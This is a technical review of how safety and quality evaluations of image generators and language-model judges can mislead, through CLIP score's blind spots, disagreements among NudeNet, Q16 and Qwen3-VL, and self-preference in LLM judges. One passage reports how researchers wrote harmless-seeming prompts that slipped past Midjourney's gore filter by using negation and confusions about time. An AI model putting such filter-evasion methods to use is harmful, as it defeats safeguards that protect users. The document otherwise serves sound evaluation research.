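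ESD had easily the best CLIP score as the metric is usually read, but the sample images Fuchi and Takagi looked at showed that all four methods had removed the tower. In its place, ESD and SPM drew pictures unrelated to the prompt, UCE drew a Paris cityscape, and the new method drew some other kind of tower. The best CLIP score went to images that had least to do with the prompt, and Fuchi and Takagi concluded that the metric was not appropriate for evaluating erasure.

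They had an interest in this conclusion because their own method had scored poorly on the Eiffel Tower, and a few sample images are weak evidence for ranking methods. But the argument doesn't depend on which method is best. Once the tower is gone from the picture, a further drop in the score measures only how much less the picture matches the prompt.

In their results for Monet's style, ESD's scores for Monet, Van Gogh and Picasso were identical to the original model's to three decimal places, although the sample image from ESD had changed from a painting into something like a photograph. Either the score did not reflect an obvious change or that row of the table is a mistake.

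Despite their different conclusions, both sides said that the field lacked a good measure of erasure and recognised that CLIP has blind spots. Fuchi and Takagi, for example, left out captions about concepts that CLIP had not learned. Their main objection does not depend on grader overlap, because a CLIP model unrelated to the generator would also give irrelevant pictures high scores. They thought the proper standard was a generator retrained from scratch without the concept, which was too expensive to build.

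### EraseEval

Fuchi and Takagi's 2025 paper proposes EraseEval, an alternative that needs fewer resources. It treats the generator as a black box, using only its prompts and output images, and gives each erasure method four scores between 0 and 1.

| Measure | What it tests | How it is calculated |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ | Whether a prompt that names the concept still produces a fitting image without it | Similarity between captions of the images before and after erasure, or 0 if the concept remains |
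| M₂ | Whether an indirect prompt brings the concept back | Similarity between the images before and after erasure, or 0 if the concept remains |
| M₃ | Whether images of other things still match their prompts | CLIP score after erasure divided by CLIP score before, capped at 1 |
| M₄ | Whether images of other things still look realistic | 1 minus the proportional rise in CMMD, a distance between sets of images based on CLIP vectors, kept between 0 and 1 |

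M₁ is based on the idea that erasing "Elon Musk" should turn a photo of Musk into a photo of somebody else, not a landscape. GPT-4o captions the images from the original and erased models, and the text encoder ModernBERT turns the captions into vectors for comparison. M₂ uses prompts that evoke the concept without naming it, such as an oak under a swirling starry night for Van Gogh. GPT-4o writes most of these prompts, and the procedure searches for ones that make the original model produce the concept.

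The final score is the fourth root of M₁ × M₂ × M₃ × M₄, so a zero on any measure makes the final score zero. For objects, a method called Receler averaged 0.957, 0.659, 0.964 and 0.974 on the four measures, which combine to 0.877.

Fuchi and Takagi ran their experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so they kept its text encoder, from CLIP ViT-L/14, out of the evaluation. Their metrics still use other CLIP-type models. M₂ compares images with EVA02-CLIP, while M₃ and M₄ use EVA02-CLIP's text encoder and the image encoder from the version of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 that takes larger images.

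EraseEval uses GPT-4o and PaliGemma together, not these encoders, to check whether the concept is still there. PaliGemma is a Google model that answers questions about images. Its image encoder also learned by matching pictures to text, but it shares no weights with OpenAI's CLIP. EraseEval therefore overlaps with the generator much less than CLIP score does on this check, which matters most to circularity.

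In Fuchi and Takagi's evaluation, GPT-4o helped produce some of the fixes, wrote most of the indirect test prompts and helped grade the results. Several erasure methods need either a harmless replacement for the concept, such as "robot" for "R2D2", or a set of training prompts, and GPT-4o supplied these.

The rule for combining the two detectors is also lenient. EraseEval gives a zero only if both GPT-4o and PaliGemma find the concept, so a method isn't penalised when a caption mentions something that isn't in the picture. But if each detector independently missed 10 per cent of the surviving concepts, the pair would miss 19 per cent. The Safe Latent Diffusion tests require only one of their graders to flag an image, which produces more false alarms but fewer misses.

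### What EraseEval found

Fuchi and Takagi applied 11 erasure methods to 18 concepts: six objects, four artists' styles, four copyrighted characters or logos and four celebrities. They generated five images per prompt for M₁ and M₂ and left out methods that needed more than five hours to erase one concept.

| Type of concept | M₁, lowest to highest | M₂, lowest to highest | Best overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
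| Objects | 0.485–0.957 | 0.279–0.659 | Receler, 0.877 |
| Styles | 0.928–0.977 | 0.178–0.578 | Receler, 0.790 |
| Copyrighted content | 0.940–0.970 | 0.425–0.688 | LocoEdit, 0.898 |
| Celebrities | 0.938–0.969 | 0.477–0.749 | Forget-Me-Not, 0.904 |

Most methods could suppress a concept when the prompt named it, but were less reliable when the prompt only hinted at it. After erasing "dog", eight of the 11 methods scored zero on M₂. Common animals were hard to erase even from direct prompts. ESD, for example, scored zero on M₁ for cats, dogs and frogs. Every method scored above 0.93 on tench, petrol pumps and golf balls, which come from the popular test set Imagenette. Fuchi and Takagi concluded that Imagenette is too easy a test to separate good methods from bad ones. Two of the three objects that Li and colleagues erased in 2026, tench and churches, are Imagenette classes.

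The methods also had very similar M₃ and M₄ scores. The main exception was SDD, which damaged the generator so badly that its M₄, and therefore its overall score, was zero for every type of concept.

SDD's results also show a limitation of M₁. Its CLIP score on ordinary prompts fell to about a third of the original model's, yet its M₁ averaged about 0.94 for each type of concept. Comparing captions apparently does little to penalise images that no longer fit the prompt, the same fault Fuchi and Takagi found with CLIP score. Most of the lower M₁ scores for individual objects are close to multiples of 0.097, as they would be if each of ten images earned either about 0.97 or nothing. In practice, M₁ therefore seems mainly to count the images in which the two detectors did not both find the concept.

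Detector errors cause a more serious problem for M₂, which compares the erased model's image with an original that contains the concept. If the concept survives and the detectors find it, the score is zero. If they miss it, the two images are likely to be very similar, so the method gets a high score for changing almost nothing.

The results for artists' styles may include such a case. ESD, SPM, SalUn and Ablating Concepts all scored zero on M₂ for Van Gogh, Monet and Hokusai. For Greg Rutkowski, a contemporary fantasy illustrator, the same four methods scored between 0.71 and 0.92, so their average on styles comes entirely from him. The methods may have erased Rutkowski's style more thoroughly, or the indirect prompts, which Fuchi and Takagi wrote by hand for this artist, may have evoked it only weakly. GPT-4o and PaliGemma may also have failed to recognise the style. The scores alone are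 not enough to tell which explanation is right, but someone who knew Rutkowski's work could tell by looking at the images.

### Judges for language models

For chat models, the evidence on grading practice is less systematic. Ulurmak and Kurban surveyed 373 studies of language-model evaluation and safety and found that organisations use different judges, attack methods and reporting conventions. Shared tests such as HarmBench and StrongREJECT standardise parts of the process. But Ulurmak and Kurban found no single broad protocol that developers of leading models apply consistently, so refusal rates are hard to compare across companies.

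Many developers describe their safety tests in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Ulurmak and Kurban treat a system card as authoritative about the tests the developer says it ran, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. They warn that using language models to evaluate language models adds uncertainty unless someone anchors the results to human judgements or success at a concrete task.

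To assess grader overlap from a system card, a reader would need to know the judge's name and version, whether it came from the same developer as the model under test, and whether it supplied labels or rewards during training. It would also help to know how often the judge agreed with human raters, provided the raters had labelled answers from the model under test. Ulurmak and Kurban show that judges vary between organisations, but not how often developers use their own models as judges.

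## Tests that score the same images with different graders

If two graders score the same images, any difference between the results comes from the graders, so the test shows how much a published figure depends on the choice of grader. It can't show which grader is right, because either one may have made a mistake, or they may define harm differently. Someone usually has to look at the images to find that out. Agreement between the graders doesn't prove they are right either, since both may have missed the same harmful images.

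### CLIP score against human raters

An early disagreement between CLIP and people comes from OpenAI's research on image generators. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, trained a generator with 3.5 billion parameters and compared two ways of making its images follow a caption. One of them, CLIP guidance, works out at each denoising step which small change to the image would most improve its match with the caption according to CLIP, and adds that change:

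new mean = model's mean + s × variance × gradient of (image vector · caption vector)

The setting s controls the strength of the guidance. The other method, classifier-free guidance, does not use CLIP. It has the generator predict the noise with and without the caption, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

By CLIP score, CLIP guidance was clearly better. Human raters then compared pairs of images and chose the one that matched the caption better or looked more like a photograph, with 1,000 comparisons for each question. Nichol and colleagues converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players:

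| Method | Matches the caption | Looks like a photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

These gaps mean classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 62 per cent of the time on captions and 71 per cent of the time on realism, counting a tie as half a win. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, images that raise the score without matching the caption any better.

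OpenAI steered the images with one CLIP model and scored them with another, the public CLIP ViT-B/16. It had trained the steering model separately on noisy images, about half of them from the original CLIP training data. The two models shared training data but no weights, and the wrong method still scored higher.

CLIP guidance did improve the images, though the CLIP score exaggerated the gain. Its rating implies that raters would judge its images a better match to their captions than unguided ones about 69 per cent of the time. The comparison is not a strict rescoring, because the CLIP scores came from small images at many guidance strengths, while the raters saw larger images at the strength that earlier raters had liked best for each method. The ratings show that CLIP score ranked the methods wrongly, but they do not prove that adversarial examples were the reason.

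The same paper tested a gentler use of CLIP, choosing among finished images. The researchers used DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier generator, to produce 256 images per caption and kept the one that CLIP scored highest. In one comparison, this cut GLIDE's win rate over DALL-E from 83 to 71 per cent on matching the caption, but only from 91 to 89 per cent on realism. Selecting images with CLIP therefore gave a real improvement in caption matching, which CLIP measures, but little in realism.

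### Texts that CLIP confuses

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) traced errors in generated images to CLIP's text encoder. They searched two collections of captions for pairs that had similar CLIP vectors but different meanings according to a separate language encoder. GPT-4 read 150 such pairs at a time, described what they had in common and wrote new pairs of the same kind. They found 14 kinds of confusion this way, including negation, spatial position and the difference between "a few" and "many".

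To test whether CLIP's confusions carried over to generated images, the researchers took 100 of the new pairs and 100 control pairs, which GPT-4 had written when prompted with randomly matched captions. They gave each pair to one of four image generators: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which group a pair came from. A pair counted as a failure if at least one image fitted the wrong sentence or neither. The failure rate was 80 per cent for the pairs that targeted CLIP's confusions and about 20 per cent for the controls.

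A grader that uses the generator's text encoder may miss these failures. If "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" have nearly the same vector, the generator receives little information about the number of cups, and CLIP score can barely penalize an image for showing the wrong number. Tong and colleagues measured the generator's errors but not CLIP's ability to grade them.

Using a different encoder may not remove the problem. Tong and colleagues also tried 27 of their inputs on DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with a language model called T5, and on DALL-E 3, whose encoder OpenAI has not disclosed. About 70 per cent failed on each. The inputs came from the figures of an earlier version of the paper, so this rate is not comparable with the 80 per cent, but it suggests that some of the confusion comes from the kind of text that all these encoders learn from.

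Negation also mattered for safety. Midjourney blocked some prompts to prevent gory images. Tong and colleagues combined negation with confusions about time to write prompts that described harmless scenes, passed the filter and still produced gore. They found many such prompts in less than ten minutes.

MJ-Bench, a benchmark for image graders published in 2025, has 672 pairs of images that test whether a grader can pick the safer one. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its results. CLIP chose correctly in 12.7 per cent of pairs if ties count as errors and 33.3 per cent if ties are left out, where guessing would give 50. GPT-4o scored 35.3 and 100 per cent. CLIP may do worse than guessing because it scores how well an image matches the prompt, and an explicit image can match an explicit prompt very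 well. This result does not carry over to Q16, which uses CLIP with vectors learned from people's ratings.

### Erased images under NudeNet, Q16 and Qwen3-VL

Kil and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how graders affect erasure results. Their paper proposes EBSG, a fix for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and compares it with earlier fixes.

To use EBSG, a person divides a harmful concept into smaller ones, such as nudity into naked bodies, sexual acts, exposed body parts and suggestive poses. Each smaller concept gets harmful phrases, example images and safe phrases such as "clothed body", which CLIP ViT-L/14 turns into vectors. While the generator removes noise, EBSG checks whether the image is heading towards the harmful concept. If it is, EBSG finds the regions that respond to each smaller concept and pushes them towards the safe phrase and away from the harmful one.

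EBSG overlaps with Q16 more than most fixes do. It uses CLIP's image and text encoders to help locate harmful regions, and the version of Q16 that Kil and colleagues used relies on the same image encoder.

The main grader in the paper is Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). It gives each image one of four labels. For nudity, "full" means clear, explicit nudity, "partial" covers swimwear, lingerie and some toplessness, "safe" means a clothed person, and "not relevant" means no human figure. The paper's main metric, the safety rate, is the share of images labelled safe or partial.

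Kil and colleagues then rescored the nudity images with NudeNet and the images from six other categories, such as violence and hate, with Q16. No image went through all three graders. These are the results for one set of 151 adversarial nudity prompts:

| Method | Flagged by NudeNet | Full nudity (Qwen) | No human figure (Qwen) | Safety rate (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.7% | 74.2% | 0.7% | 25.2% |
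| RECE | 13.9% | 1.3% | 28.5% | 70.2% |
| SAFREE | 29.1% | 21.2% | 7.9% | 70.9% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 6.0% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 70.2% |
| EBSG | 9.3% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% |

SAFREE changes the vectors of harmful words in the prompt, and SGF adds a form of guidance to it. On all four sets of nudity prompts in the paper, SAFREE with SGF ranked first when NudeNet graded the images, but EBSG ranked first by Qwen's safety rate.

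The graders' harm results differ most for SAFREE with SGF. NudeNet flagged 9 of its 151 images, but Qwen labelled 39 as full nudity, so NudeNet missed at least 30 of those 39. For the original model, NudeNet flagged more images than Qwen labelled as full nudity. These counts are consistent with the fix having shifted nudity into forms that NudeNet doesn't detect, although NudeNet has no known connection to the generator.

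Qwen's errors probably don't explain all 30 disagreements. In a human study by Kil and colleagues, its labels matched the majority of raters on 93 per cent of 43 nudity images, with safe and partial treated as one label. But that study used images from the original model, SAFREE and EBSG, and none from SAFREE with SGF. Kil and colleagues also set NudeNet to flag only detections with a confidence of at least 0.8, which reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. Looking at the 30 or more disputed images would quickly show which grader was right.

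### Images that pass because they show nothing relevant

Kil and colleagues argue that NudeNet and Q16 give good scores to fixes that break the generator, because an image that has collapsed into noise contains nothing to flag. They show examples but do not report how many images collapsed. Their tables do give a minimum for a broader group, the images that Qwen labelled not relevant.

On a set of 79 nudity prompts, RECE produced 36 images with no human figure. NudeNet flagged 7 images in total, so at least 29 of those 36 passed. For self-harm, Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting produced 52 irrelevant images out of 60, and Q16 flagged 8, so at least 44 passed. This fix ranked first by Q16 but last by Qwen's safety rate, at 5 per cent compared with 43 per cent for the original model.

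Many of these images may be clear. Kil and colleagues inspected every irrelevant image from a later experiment with EBSG and found that all of them were coherent pictures that no longer matched the request, and none were noise.

Passing an image of noise is also not a mistake about harm, because noise contains no nudity. Qwen itself detected no full nudity in RECE's 79 images. The graders' results differ here because an image must also stay on topic to count toward the safety rate. A fix that turns requests for nudity into noise has removed the nudity but damaged the generator. That is a good reason to report both results, but it isn't evidence that the fix and its grader share a blind spot.

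### Did Q16 favour the fixes?

Comparing Q16's flags with Qwen's "full" labels does not take relevance into account. The table below averages the published rates over the six categories other than nudity and gives each fix's reduction from the original model's rate.

| Method | Flagged by Q16 | Reduction | Full violation (Qwen) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.1% | – | 68.9% | – |
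| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest | 36.1% | 49% | 26.1% | 62% |
| SAFREE | 27.5% | 61% | 48.4% | 30% |
| SAFREE + Safe Denoiser | 31.4% | 56% | 19.2% | 72% |
| SAFREE + SGF | 30.0% | 58% | 21.4% | 69% |
| EBSG | 30.8% | 57% | 13.9% | 80% |

Q16's overlap with EBSG did not give EBSG an advantage. EBSG's measured reduction was smaller with Q16 than with Qwen, as was the case for nine of the ten fixes in the full comparison.

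SAFREE is the exception. It had the lowest average flag rate under Q16, but Qwen labelled almost half of its images as full violations. For self-harm, Q16 flagged 13 of 60 images and Qwen labelled 37 as full violations, so at least 24 of those 37 passed Q16. SAFREE and Q16 both work with CLIP vectors, so a shared blind spot is plausible.

The other possibility is that Qwen exaggerated the harm, and the human study gives some reason to think so. Twenty volunteers labelled 400 images across eight kinds of harm, and 328 images received at least three votes. When the "safe" and "partial" labels were combined, Qwen matched the majority on 82.6 per cent of those 328 images. Agreement ranged from 93 per cent for sexual content to 70 per cent for harassment. Qwen found 32 of the 34 images that people called full violations, but it also applied that label to 53 of the other 294, a false alarm rate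 of 18 per cent.

A standard formula corrects for both kinds of error:

true share = (labelled share − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

This gives (48.4 − 18.0) / (94.1 − 18.0), or about 40 per cent, for SAFREE and about 67 per cent for the original model. The fall from 67 to 40 per cent is a corrected reduction of about 40 per cent, compared with 61 per cent when measured with Q16. If the correction is sound, the Q16 figure for SAFREE's effect is about 20 percentage points too high.

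The correction assumes that Qwen's error rates were the same for every method. That can't be quite right, because Qwen labelled 13.9 per cent of EBSG's images harmful, which is below the assumed false alarm rate, so the formula gives EBSG a negative amount of harm. The study included SAFREE's images, but its published results combine all the methods. It also did not compare Q16 or NudeNet with the volunteers. As Kil and colleagues acknowledge, a difference in rankings does not show which grader is correct about a particular image.

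The choice of prompts probably hid some of Q16's weaknesses. For each category, the paper used the 60 prompts that Q16 rated most toxic. Harm that Q16 always misses would rarely have appeared in the test, so the comparison provides little evidence about passive overlap. It is better suited to detecting harm that a fix changed into a form Q16 misses.

Qwen's results may also be biased. Kil and colleagues chose EBSG's settings separately for each category, using small sets of held-out prompts. With one setting for all seven categories, including sexual content, EBSG's average safety rate fell from 73.6 to 66.0 per cent, compared with 64.8 for TRCE, the strongest competitor. If the researchers used Qwen's labels to choose the settings, some of EBSG's lead came from tuning it to the grader.

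### When NudeNet sees nudity that isn't there

NudeNet can also make a fix look worse than it is. *VisualErase* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of images, one containing the unwanted concept and one edited to remove it. For nudity, the edit added clothes. The paper then tested the model with UDA, an automated attack that searches for prompts that bring the nudity back. Each test case combined the model's ordinary output with its output under attack, and counted as positive if either was judged to show nudity. NudeNet flagged 36 of the 118 cases, while a stricter protocol found no recognisable nudity in any of them.

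Eight of NudeNet's apparent false alarms appear in the paper. They include male torsos, clothed people, armour, puppets and blurred patches that resemble censorship.

The stricter protocol used LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built for safety checks, to answer two questions about each image. One was whether explicit anatomy was recognisable, and the other was about the composition as a whole. An image counted as nude only if LlavaGuard was confident enough on both questions. In addition, either LlavaGuard had to be especially confident about the anatomy or NudeNet's confidence had to reach 0.70.

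Xiang and colleagues set the thresholds using 83 labelled images. On those images the protocol made no false alarms and found 15 of the 19 that showed nudity, or 79 per cent. These figures may be optimistic, since the same images determined the thresholds. Even so, if two of the 118 cases really contained nudity and the protocol had a 21 per cent chance of missing each, it would miss both only about 4 per cent of the time, assuming the misses were independent. But if the fixed model produced a kind of nudity that LlavaGuard doesn't recognise, the protocol could miss many cases at once.

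Part of the disagreement is about what counts as erased. The protocol counts an image as erased if strong blur hides the anatomy, and the fixed model sometimes produced such blur itself. A person might still consider the blurred image a nude. The same researchers wrote this definition and developed the fix being tested, although they published the NudeNet results beside the stricter ones.

The change of grader altered the rankings too. These are the results for another attack, TINA+, which tries to recover the concept without using text:

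| Model | Positive under NudeNet | Positive under the stricter protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100.0% | 42.4% |
| ESD | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| SalUn | 73.7% | 47.5% |
| STEREO | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| VisualErase | 19.5% | 0.0% |

Of the nine fixes in the full comparison, SalUn ranked second when NudeNet graded the images but tied for last under the stricter protocol. VisualErase ranked first under both.

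NudeNet missed apparent nudity in one experiment and raised false alarms in the other, perhaps partly because the experiments used different confidence thresholds. Xiang and colleagues counted detections with a confidence of at least 0.45, while Kil and colleagues required 0.8. A lower threshold catches more nudity but also mistakes more armour for nudity, so NudeNet scores from two papers are hard to compare unless both used the same threshold.

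Other specialised detectors also raise false alarms. In tests of erasing Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector counted eight images from three attacks as successful recoveries, but Xiang and colleagues saw no recognisable likeness in any of them. When they erased tench, a standard image classifier mislabelled fishing scenes, blurred objects and other fish as tench so often that the researchers reported no detailed scores.

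A detector that has no connection to the generator can still be used to build the fix. Xiang and colleagues used NudeNet's detections to decide where to add clothes in their training images. Kim, Cha and colleagues similarly kept only the nude training images that a detector called ImageGuard recognised (*Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation*, 2026). A fix built this way gets no examples of the nudity that its detector misses, and researchers who grade it with the same detector could miss that nudity again. In the VisualErase tests, any such effect was too small to stop NudeNet from reporting more nudity than the stricter protocol.

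### CLIP encoders inside vision-language graders

Replacing Q16 with a vision-language model may not remove CLIP from the evaluation. These models need an image encoder to turn a picture into vectors the language model can use, and many developers reuse an existing encoder instead of training one. LLaVA-1.5, a widely used open model, uses the image encoder from the version of CLIP ViT-L/14 that accepts larger images.

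LlavaGuard belongs to the LLaVA family, whose members do not all use the same encoder. LLaVA-OneVision, a later member, replaced CLIP with SigLIP, a Google encoder that also learned by matching images to text. Xiang and colleagues do not specify the version of LlavaGuard in their protocol, so readers can't tell whether it shares an encoder family with the generator.

Qwen3-VL's developers started with the encoder from SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP, and trained it further. Like PaliGemma's encoder in EraseEval, this encoder shares no weights with OpenAI's CLIP, but all three learned from images and captions collected from the web.

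A vision-language model that contains CLIP can still distinguish images that Q16 can't. Q16 receives a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576, one for each small patch, so LLaVA-1.5 may have access to details that the single vector loses. On the MJ-Bench safety pairs, leaving out ties, LLaVA-1.5 chose the safer image 60.7 per cent of the time, compared with 33.3 per cent for CLIP alone. But a version of LLaVA-1.6, which also uses a CLIP encoder, chose it only 45.6 per cent of the time. Readers who know which encoder a grader uses know where to look for shared blind spots, but the grader's accuracy also depends on how the rest of the model uses the encoder's output.

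## Comparisons of judges from the same and from other model families

A chat model and its judge belong to the same family if one developer built both, usually with similar data and methods. Same-family preference is a judge's tendency to rate outputs from its own family higher than their quality warrants. Researchers have measured it mostly on general tasks, such as answering questions and summarising articles, and only a few studies have looked for it in safety scores.

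### The crossed design and the corrected estimator

In a crossed design, every judge assesses every candidate model, and the results form a grid with one row per judge and one column per candidate. Comparing the candidates within one row is not enough to show that a judge is biased. If a Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than other models' answers, it may be biased, or Qwen's answers may be better, in which case an impartial judge would also support them more.

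*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used a crossed design with four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. In each trial, a judge chose the better of two answers to the same prompt, written by models from different families. If an answer came from the judge's own family, a different model in that family had written it. The 194 prompts, six pairings of families, two orders of presentation and four judges produced 9,312 judgments.

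Each comparison divides one point between two answers, so the average support is 0.5. The support that judge j gives candidate family c can then be split into parts:

support(j, c) = 0.5 + q(c) + e(j, c)

Here q(c) is the general strength of candidate family c, and e(j, c) is the extra support that judge j gives it. By definition, q sums to zero over the four families, and e sums to zero over each row and each column.

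Take one family, and let q be its strength and e the extra support from its own judge. That judge's average support for the other three families is 0.5 − q/3 − e/3. Reading along the row therefore gives

(0.5 + q + e) − (0.5 − q/3 − e/3) = 4/3 × (q + e)

A strong family has a large q, so its judge looks biased even if e is zero. A weak family's judge can look impartial when it is not. Awuni and colleagues instead read down the column, holding the candidate fixed and varying the judge. The other three judges' average support for the family is 0.5 + q − e/3, which gives

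(0.5 + q + e) − (0.5 + q − e/3) = 4/3 × e

The family's strength cancels out. These are the results by both methods, in percentage points:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Along the row | Corrected lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | +16 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | +6 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | +6 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 0 | +7.6 |

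The Qwen and Yi judges gave their own families the same lift. Along the row, however, the Qwen judge looks heavily biased and the Yi judge looks fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. The average lift across the four families was 6.7 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Both methods give this average, because the differences in strength cancel out.

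The corrected lift is larger than the bonus a judge gives its own family, because each of the other three judges marks a candidate down when its opponent is from that judge's family. If every judge adds the same bonus for its own family, a lift of 6.7 points corresponds to a bonus of 5.0 points compared with a neutral judge.

A lift of even 5 points would matter on a leaderboard. When Awuni and colleagues checked AlpacaEval 2.0, which a language model scores, the median gap between neighbours in the top ten was 1.09 points. The size of the lift is less certain than its direction. It was positive in all 72 variants of the analysis, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Without the Qwen judge, it fell to 3.7 points.

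Swapping the order of the two answers also changed the judges' choice of winner in 55.4 per cent of cases. Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties. This prevents a tendency to choose the first answer from being mistaken for family bias, but it also hides any real preference in those cases. In the remaining cases the lift was 21.1 points, although the more consistent judges contributed more of these cases.

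### Could better answers explain the preference?

Comparing the judges down the column controls only for the quality that they detect on average. A Qwen judge's extra support for Qwen's answers would be deserved if it detected real merits that the other judges missed, such as a correct step in a difficult argument.

Awuni and colleagues tried to rule this out with human labels. Three people with graduate training in language processing compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 could be matched to verdicts from all four judges. In a regression on those 248 pairs, sharing a family multiplied the odds of a judge's support by 1.45. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed the figure to 1.47.

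Controlling for the human verdict is a weaker check than it appears. Every answer in the matched set had exactly one same-family judge among its four, regardless of the human verdict. Sharing a family was therefore uncorrelated with that verdict by design, so controlling for it could hardly have changed the result. Determining whether the extra support from same-family judges was deserved would require checking whether it went mainly to answers that people also preferred.

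In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) formalize the objection for judges that assess their own answers. If δ is the quality gap between a judge's answer and a rival's, and b is the judge's bias, the chance that it picks its own answer is σ(δ + b), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A judge could therefore pick its own answers often because they are better (a large δ) or because it is biased (a large b). To separate the two, Chen and colleagues take the rate at which the judge picks its own answers and subtract σ(δ), the rate at which an unbiased judge would pick them. They estimate σ(δ) from the combined verdicts of three strong models from other families, which matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 pairs.

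In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3 per cent of the time, while the three reference models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5 per cent of the time. By that standard, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers. A comparison with the Llama model alone, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0 per cent of the time, would have suggested that Qwen was biased towards itself.

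Human scores do more work in Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 prompts, giving 5,364 answers. The same nine models then scored the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and helpfulness, and so did three trained human raters per answer. The researchers fitted this model:

judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus + adjustment for the quality being scored

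The baseline accounts for how lenient or strict the judge is, and β accounts for how closely it follows human opinion. A family bonus above zero means the judge scores models from its own family higher than other models whose answers people rated equally good. GPT and Claude judges gave such a bonus, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama also had the smallest lift in the study by Awuni and colleagues, though that study used a later version of Llama and a different task.

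The bonuses were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of about 0.02 could reverse the order of two leading models. The human scores were also noisy. The raters' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, partly because most scores were high. Controlling for quality with noisy scores removes only some of the real differences in quality, and the rest can be mistaken for bias. But the GPT and Claude bonuses remained when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of judges from other families.

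Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, addressed the same objection differently, by comparing only answers whose scores from two reference models differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Across 20 models, more capable judges were often no less biased towards their own answers than less capable ones, and were sometimes more biased.

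Chen and colleagues had found the opposite. Excess self-preference fell from 41.7 percentage points in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 2.1 in one with 14 billion. The two results may be compatible, because Yang and colleagues first excluded judges that could not reliably recognise a clearly better answer, and very small models might fail that test. Greater ability may remove the bias that comes from being unable to judge at all without removing the rest.

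In some studies, self-preference disappears after controlling for quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) at first found that judges scored their own selections higher than those of other models. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The paper found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and removing two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

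In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of scientific agents, the judge GPT-5.6 Sol ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from the same family, second of nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The researchers could not tell whether Sol recognised the work of a related model or judged the work differently on its merits, and they called Luna's combined ranking their least trustworthy number.

### Familiar text and shared mistakes

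Judges may prefer same-family answers because they favour text that is easy for them to predict. A language model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, in a text. Awuni and colleagues recorded these probabilities for the first 400 characters of each answer. Judges gave tokens in same-family answers a typical probability of about 0.50, compared with 0.25 for answers from other families.

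When the researchers added this difference in predictability to their regression, the coefficient for sharing a model family fell by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant. They do not conclude that predictability causes 61 per cent of the preference, since a clear, well-organised answer might be both easier to predict and better.

Experiments that change the wording give more direct evidence. Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, which cut the excess self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Mahbub and Feng (2026) found in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that replacing a few words with synonyms also reduced self-preference. But the preference came back when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly, so judges apparently respond to something in the content as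 well as the wording.

Shared mistakes are one candidate. Goel and colleagues measured them with CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), the refined version of k. It compares the probabilities that two models give to each option in a multiple-choice question. For one question, the observed agreement is

p₁(A) × p₂(A) + p₁(B) × p₂(B) + …

If one model gives option A 0.8 and option B 0.2, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the agreement is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. CAPA uses the average over all questions. The agreement expected by chance depends on a₁ and a₂, the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. If every question has n options,

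expected agreement = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) / (n − 1)

CAPA then puts the observed and expected agreement into the formula for k.

With four options and a₁ = a₂ = 0.7, the expected agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, CAPA is (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A score of zero means that the models agree as often as two independent models with the same accuracies would.

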